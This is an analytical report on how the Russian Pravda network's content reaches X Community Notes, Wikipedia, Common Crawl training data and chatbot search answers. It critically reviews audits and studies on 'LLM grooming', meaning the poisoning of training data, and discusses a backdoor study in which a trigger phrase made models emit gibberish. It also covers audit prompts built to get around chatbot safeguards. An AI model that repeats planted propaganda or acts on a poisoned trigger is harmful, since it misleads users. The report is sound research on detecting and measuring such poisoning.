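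CheckFirst is probably right that most Pravda content on X never gets a visible note, although its comparison does not establish this. The evidence is weaker for the content that many people see, which matters most.

AI has changed the program considerably since then. X allowed the first AI note writer in September 2025, and by September 2026 the number of notes shown per day had risen by 86 percent, according to Miller, Baxter and colleagues. In June 2026, X's own AI writer produced 41 percent of all proposed notes and 52 percent of those shown. Indicator, an outside publication that covers online deception, similarly found that eight AI contributors wrote half of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May. People still rate the notes, and about 30 percent of the posts with a visible note had no AI-written proposal.

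It is less clear how much this helps with Pravda content. The AI writers work from lists of posts on which users have requested a note or signalled doubt in other ways, such as asking Grok whether a post is true. Half of the posts on the longest list were already more than three hours old when they were added. X's AI writer also skips posts that seem unlikely to attract enough ratings. This is a sensible use of volunteers' time, but it means most obscure posts with Pravda links will go without notes.

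AI-written notes are not always better than human ones. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) describes a field test in which 13 percent of AI-written notes reached helpful status, compared with 18 percent of human ones, though the AI notes came later and had less time to collect ratings. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that the Tow Center found numerous AI notes that were inaccurate or lacked context. In one case, a screenshot of an AI-written note spread a false claim before contributors had finished rating the note.

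The same limits probably apply at Meta, which launched its own version of Community Notes in April 2025 using X's open-source algorithm, according to ISD. Meta has ended its professional fact-checking program in the United States, which could make notes harder to write. The writers who exposed the E! News video relied partly on AFP's fact-checks, and PolitiFact checked the same video as part of Meta's program.

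## What the findings mean for chatbots and training data

In Lesplingart and Châtelet's test, ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity did not warn users about the Pravda network or refuse to direct them to its sites, even though some of the sources they listed pointed to reports exposing it. DFRLab does not publish the questions or the number of answers, so nobody can repeat the test or calculate a rate. Some of the questions may have been about news-pravda.com itself, and a chatbot citing the site would be more worrying if the user had asked about something else.

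The article gives one example, in which an analyst at InfoEpi Lab asked ChatGPT about a transgender statistic and ChatGPT cited news-pravda. The only chatbot answer DFRLab quotes from its own test is a line from Gemini about EU leaders rejecting military aid "to Kiev for 2025". DFRLab calls this claim unverified but does not show that it was false.

The chatbots seem to have searched the web when they answered, so the test gives no information about their training data. Text from the network could reach a chatbot through Wikipedia, the web crawls that developers use for training, or live search, and the evidence for each route is quite different.

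### Wikipedia

Suppose a Telegram channel reports that a Russian colonel has died in Ukraine, and a Pravda site copies the post. A Wikipedia editor adds the colonel to a list of losses and cites the Pravda page in a footnote. A developer later downloads Wikipedia, perhaps strips out the footnotes, and puts the remaining text into a training dataset. A model trained on that dataset may learn the claim and repeat it to someone who asks about the colonel.

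CheckFirst measured only the Pravda links in Wikipedia footnotes. It did not check whether any dataset included the sentences that cite them or whether any model had learned those sentences. A dataset built from Wikipedia's text would contain what the editor wrote, which may well be true, but not the Pravda page itself. The Atlantic Council nevertheless describes Western audiences' exposure to pro-Kremlin messaging through chatbots trained on material such as Wikipedia as a "direct consequence" of the network's activity.

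DFRLab illustrates Wikipedia's importance with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. It writes that Wikipedia supplied about 3 billion of the 499 billion tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data, or 3 percent. Those tokens are only 0.6 percent of the total, and the 3 percent is Wikipedia's weight in training. Training therefore used Wikipedia text about five times as often as its share of the collection would suggest. This helps DFRLab's argument, because an error in Wikipedia then counts for more than one on an ordinary web page. GPT-3 is still a poor example, since OpenAI trained it before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and most of the growth in Pravda links came afterwards.

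Links could also matter indirectly. Andreyeva argues in *Taming the Machines* that Wikipedia links make the sites look more authoritative to crawlers and language models. This is possible, but Wikipedia marks its external links with a "nofollow" tag, a request that search engines not treat them as endorsements. She also credits VIGINUM with documenting systematic insertion of the links, but the agency had described one user adding two links.

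### Web crawls

Pravda pages can also get into training data without going through Wikipedia. Developers build many training datasets from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages whose monthly releases each contain roughly 2 billion pages. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that the whole archive contained only 37 of the network's English-language articles in November 2024, but roughly 40,000 a year later. The first figure was probably low partly because the network had only recently moved to news-pravda.com.

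Even 40,000 pages would be only 0.002 percent of a single monthly release. The pages could matter more on narrow subjects about which little else exists, and DFRLab expects the effect to be clearer in languages with less training data than English. It attributes the growth partly to the sites' sitemaps, which list their pages for crawlers. But ordinary news sites have sitemaps too, so this is weak evidence that the operators had language models in mind.

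Developers remove duplicates and low-quality text before training a model, so a page in Common Crawl may not be used. This may eliminate many Pravda articles, since they are copies, but a deduplication program could also keep the Pravda copy and discard the original.

To find out what a model had learned, DFRLab used Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta. A base model has not had the extra training that turns it into a chatbot, and continues whatever text it receives. The researchers gave it the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether it produced the rest. If the model continues a long passage word for word, the text was almost certainly in its training data.

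| Material | In Common Crawl | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 RT article on supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 copies in 2023 | Reproduced almost word for word |
| RRN, a site run by the Russian operation Doppelgänger | Nearly 10,000 pages in 2023 | Not reproduced |
| Articles from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms | Many pages, but those checked had no article text | Not reproduced |
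| Chinese state television press release on the Iraq War | Readable text | Reproduced almost word for word |

The RT result shows that Russian state propaganda has entered the training data of a major model. The RRN result is harder to interpret because models memorise only a small part of their training data, so RRN's articles may have been included without leaving a trace that this method could detect. Even if a model can recite an article about the biological weapons story, a chatbot built on it might still reject the story when asked.

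The test could not cover most Pravda content because Llama's training data ended in December 2023, and the network published most of its articles after that. It could have covered the older sites, such as crimea-news.com, which account for most of the Wikipedia links. But the result would have been hard to interpret, because a model that reproduces a TASS report could have learned it from TASS or from any site that copied it. Researchers would need to look for text that exists only in the Pravda version, such as a mistranslation.

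DFRLab goes beyond these results in writing that training data "has already been compromised" and that the network is "almost certainly" meant to influence language models. It cites an October 2025 study by the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, which it describes as showing that 250 malicious documents can compromise a model's answers. The study tested a much narrower effect, using documents that contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, and the models learned to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared. The number of documents needed stayed about the same for models of up to 13 billion parameters. But the study does not show that 250 news articles can make a model repeat a false claim about Ukraine, especially when the model was also trained on many accurate articles on the same subject.

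In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi tried to count the network's pages by searching 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents for 306 domains. He found nearly 2 million matches for 2024 alone, but the list probably included unrelated newspapers, such as *Ukrainska Pravda* and the long-established Slovak daily *Pravda*. A third of all matches were in Slovak and another third were in Ukrainian. Brandizzi classified only about 2.68 percent of the matching documents as hardcore propaganda. He also found matches in Nemotron, a filtered dataset from the chipmaker Nvidia, including 21,998 in its high-quality section, but these may also include pages from unrelated newspapers.

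At least one developer, the Latvian company Tilde, has filtered its training data partly in response to such findings. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026), which describes the company's model for 34 European languages, cites the DFRLab and CheckFirst investigation as a reason for the filtering. Tilde removed websites on blacklists of banned propaganda domains, but the paper does not specify whether the lists included Pravda sites. The remaining Russian text still contained anti-Ukrainian propaganda, so Tilde sorted that text into 200 topics and deleted those with keywords about geopolitics, history, war and LGBT people. This removed about 5 percent of the Russian documents.

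The topic filter was crude because it also deleted accurate Russian-language reporting on the war. It applied only to Russian text, so a Pravda article machine-translated into Latvian or Polish would have passed unless its domain was blacklisted.

### Web search

Most of the evidence on chatbots concerns search. The best-known figure comes from NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims from the Pravda network and reported that they repeated the claims 33 percent of the time. According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, the chatbots debunked the claims in 48 percent of answers, and 18 percent of answers were inconclusive.

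Andreyeva adds that 56 of the 450 answers linked to Pravda sites. If about 150 answers repeated a false claim, at least 94 of those had no Pravda link. The chatbots could have taken these claims from any other site that carried them, since the network copies all its content from other sources.

Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) makes clear that 3.6 million is the American Sunlight Project's estimate of how many articles the network published in a year. Sadeghi and Blachez also mistakenly write that this many articles are "now incorporated in the outputs of Western AI systems". A test of 15 claims cannot show how many of the articles had any effect. DFRLab repeated the mistake when it wrote that AI tools had incorporated "millions of records" from the network.

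A second study found much lower rates. For *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok on 22 April 2025. They ran four copies of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, which gave 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5 percent) supported a false claim and 34 (8 percent) cited a Pravda site. Four answers cited a Pravda site in support of a false claim.

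| Type of question | Example | Answers | Answers with a Pravda link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely covered claims | Whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine | 96 | 0 |
| Claims from NewsGuard's audit | Whether Zelenskyy banned Truth Social | 160 | 14 |
| Details found only in Pravda stories | Whether the Pentagon supervises 13 weapons laboratories in Armenia | 160 | 20 |

The wording of the questions probably explains part of the gap between 33 and 5 percent. NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelenskyy ban Truth Social?", according to Militarnyi's *Russia ‘Infected’ Chatbots with Propaganda*, and six of the ten chatbots repeated the false claim that he had. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it. They also told the chatbots to answer yes or no, explain the answer and list their sources, which may have encouraged more careful checking. The studies also differed in the chatbots and claims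 they tested, and Alyukov and colleagues ran theirs after NewsGuard's audit had drawn attention to the problem.

Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions or its method of classifying answers, and for using obscure questions designed to get around the chatbots' safeguards. They also accuse it of not separating answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as false. NewsGuard's breakdown appears to contradict this last criticism, because it counts debunked claims separately.

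Most of the false answers and most of the Pravda links came from different chatbots. Gemini produced about 14 of the 21 false answers but never cited a Pravda site, while Copilot produced 28 of the 34 answers with Pravda links. Counting links is therefore a poor way to measure how often chatbots give false answers, at least in this small sample.

### Grooming and data voids

The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, popularised the term "LLM grooming" in connection with the Pravda network. The term means publishing large amounts of material so that language models will learn or cite it. In February 2025 the group warned that the network's content was probably flooding training data. Its main evidence was that the sites publish millions of articles but have hardly any human readers. But a contractor paid by volume might also produce such sites, and the network's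 earliest sites are about nine years older than ChatGPT.

Alyukov and colleagues think data voids better explain the Pravda links. If nobody reliable has written about a supposed laboratory in Armenia, a search for it will mostly return the sites that made or copied the claim, and the chatbot has little else to use. They argue that if grooming had worked, Pravda links would have appeared with all kinds of questions, including those about widely covered claims. They also point out that the network copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not the Western media have covered it, which one would not expect from an operation aimed at gaps.

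People who believe in grooming can reasonably reply that data voids explain how it works. Sadeghi (2025) argues in *AI and Data Voids* that propagandists create and fill these voids on purpose. In January 2025, Russian state media invented a Danish F-16 instructor called Jepp Hansen and reported that he had died in a Russian strike. Nobody else had written about Hansen's death because he did not exist, and chatbots from Meta and You.com repeated the story. A network that copies everything will also fill many voids without looking for them.

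Sadeghi is an editor at NewsGuard, which sells AI companies data on false claims. But some evidence in Sadeghi's article suggests that chatbots can repeat Russian claims without the Pravda sites. By NewsGuard's May 2025 audit, some chatbots had stopped citing the sites but still repeated Russian claims from other unreliable sources.

Counting links in chatbots' answers cannot show whether grooming through training data works. A link shows only that the chatbot found the page while searching, and a model that learned a false claim in training can repeat it without citing anything. A false claim without a link might have come from training, from a page the chatbot read but did not cite, or from the wording of the question. To find out, researchers would need to switch off web search, compare models trained before and after the network's expansion, and ideally inspect the training data, which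 companies rarely allow.

There is better evidence that some Russian operators want to influence chatbots. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist who lives in Moscow, told a conference there in January 2025 that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". More concrete evidence comes from the leaked Social Design Agency files, 73 of which Baker and Bengani reviewed for Bloomberg, dating from May 2023 to April 2026. According to a planning document for Germany dated 15 January, the project had created 200,000 web pages and had a target of "training" six AI platforms a month with edited articles. The agency planned media outlets and fake think tanks alongside its Wikipedia-style sites.

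These documents show that a Moscow contractor working for the Kremlin considered chatbots a target, but not that the plan worked. Contractors have an incentive to exaggerate in documents that justify their budgets. By the time Bloomberg found three Wikipedia-style sites for Armenia, their hosting company had suspended them. The files make it more plausible that TigerWeb, a different operator, has the same aim, but do not prove it.

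### Later audits

In October 2025, ISD published a test that asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek questions in five languages about the war in Ukraine. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, found that 18 percent of the 300 answers cited Russian state-attributed sources. The share was 11 percent for neutral questions and 24 percent for those that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view. Only two links led to the Pravda network. In answers to questions in three languages, ChatGPT cited an RT article that an Azerbaijani website had reposted, so laundered content can reach chatbot answers without passing through Pravda sites.

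The newest audits cover other outlets or Russian propaganda more broadly:

| Audit | What it covered | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Demos, July 2026 | Claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, an organisation under EU sanctions | About one in six of 3,000 answers supported the claims, and 52% refuted them |
| NPR and NewsGuard, August 2026 | Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods | Six chatbots mostly debunked them and did better than four search engines |
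| Reporters Without Borders, September 2026 | RT, Sputnik and other sanctioned Russian outlets | Three of six chatbots gave full summaries when asked for the outlets' news |
| GDI, October 2026 | Kremlin-aligned sites, on topics with little mainstream coverage | Two models repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of answers |

The Demos figures come from *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (InternetUA, 2026), and the Reporters Without Borders figures come from *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia’s sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (Poukhli, 2026). *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots in the NPR test.

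These numbers do not show whether chatbots are getting better or worse. Reporters Without Borders asked for RT and Sputnik by name, which tests whether chatbots comply with sanctions, not whether they present propaganda as true. GDI chose topics because they lacked reliable coverage. Its 70 percent figure is also less alarming than it looks, because it includes answers that repeated a claim and then questioned it. According to GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 presented the claim as true in 28 percent of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral Large in 48 percent. As shares of all answers, these are still high, at roughly a fifth for Claude and a third for Mistral.

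GDI also tested the obvious remedy by giving Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude from search. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list, and for only one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the false or contested claim hardly differed, at 10 and 13 out of 34. The sample is small, but the result fits what NewsGuard found in May 2025. Blocking Pravda sites would keep chatbots from sending people to them, but the same claims would often still be available elsewhere.
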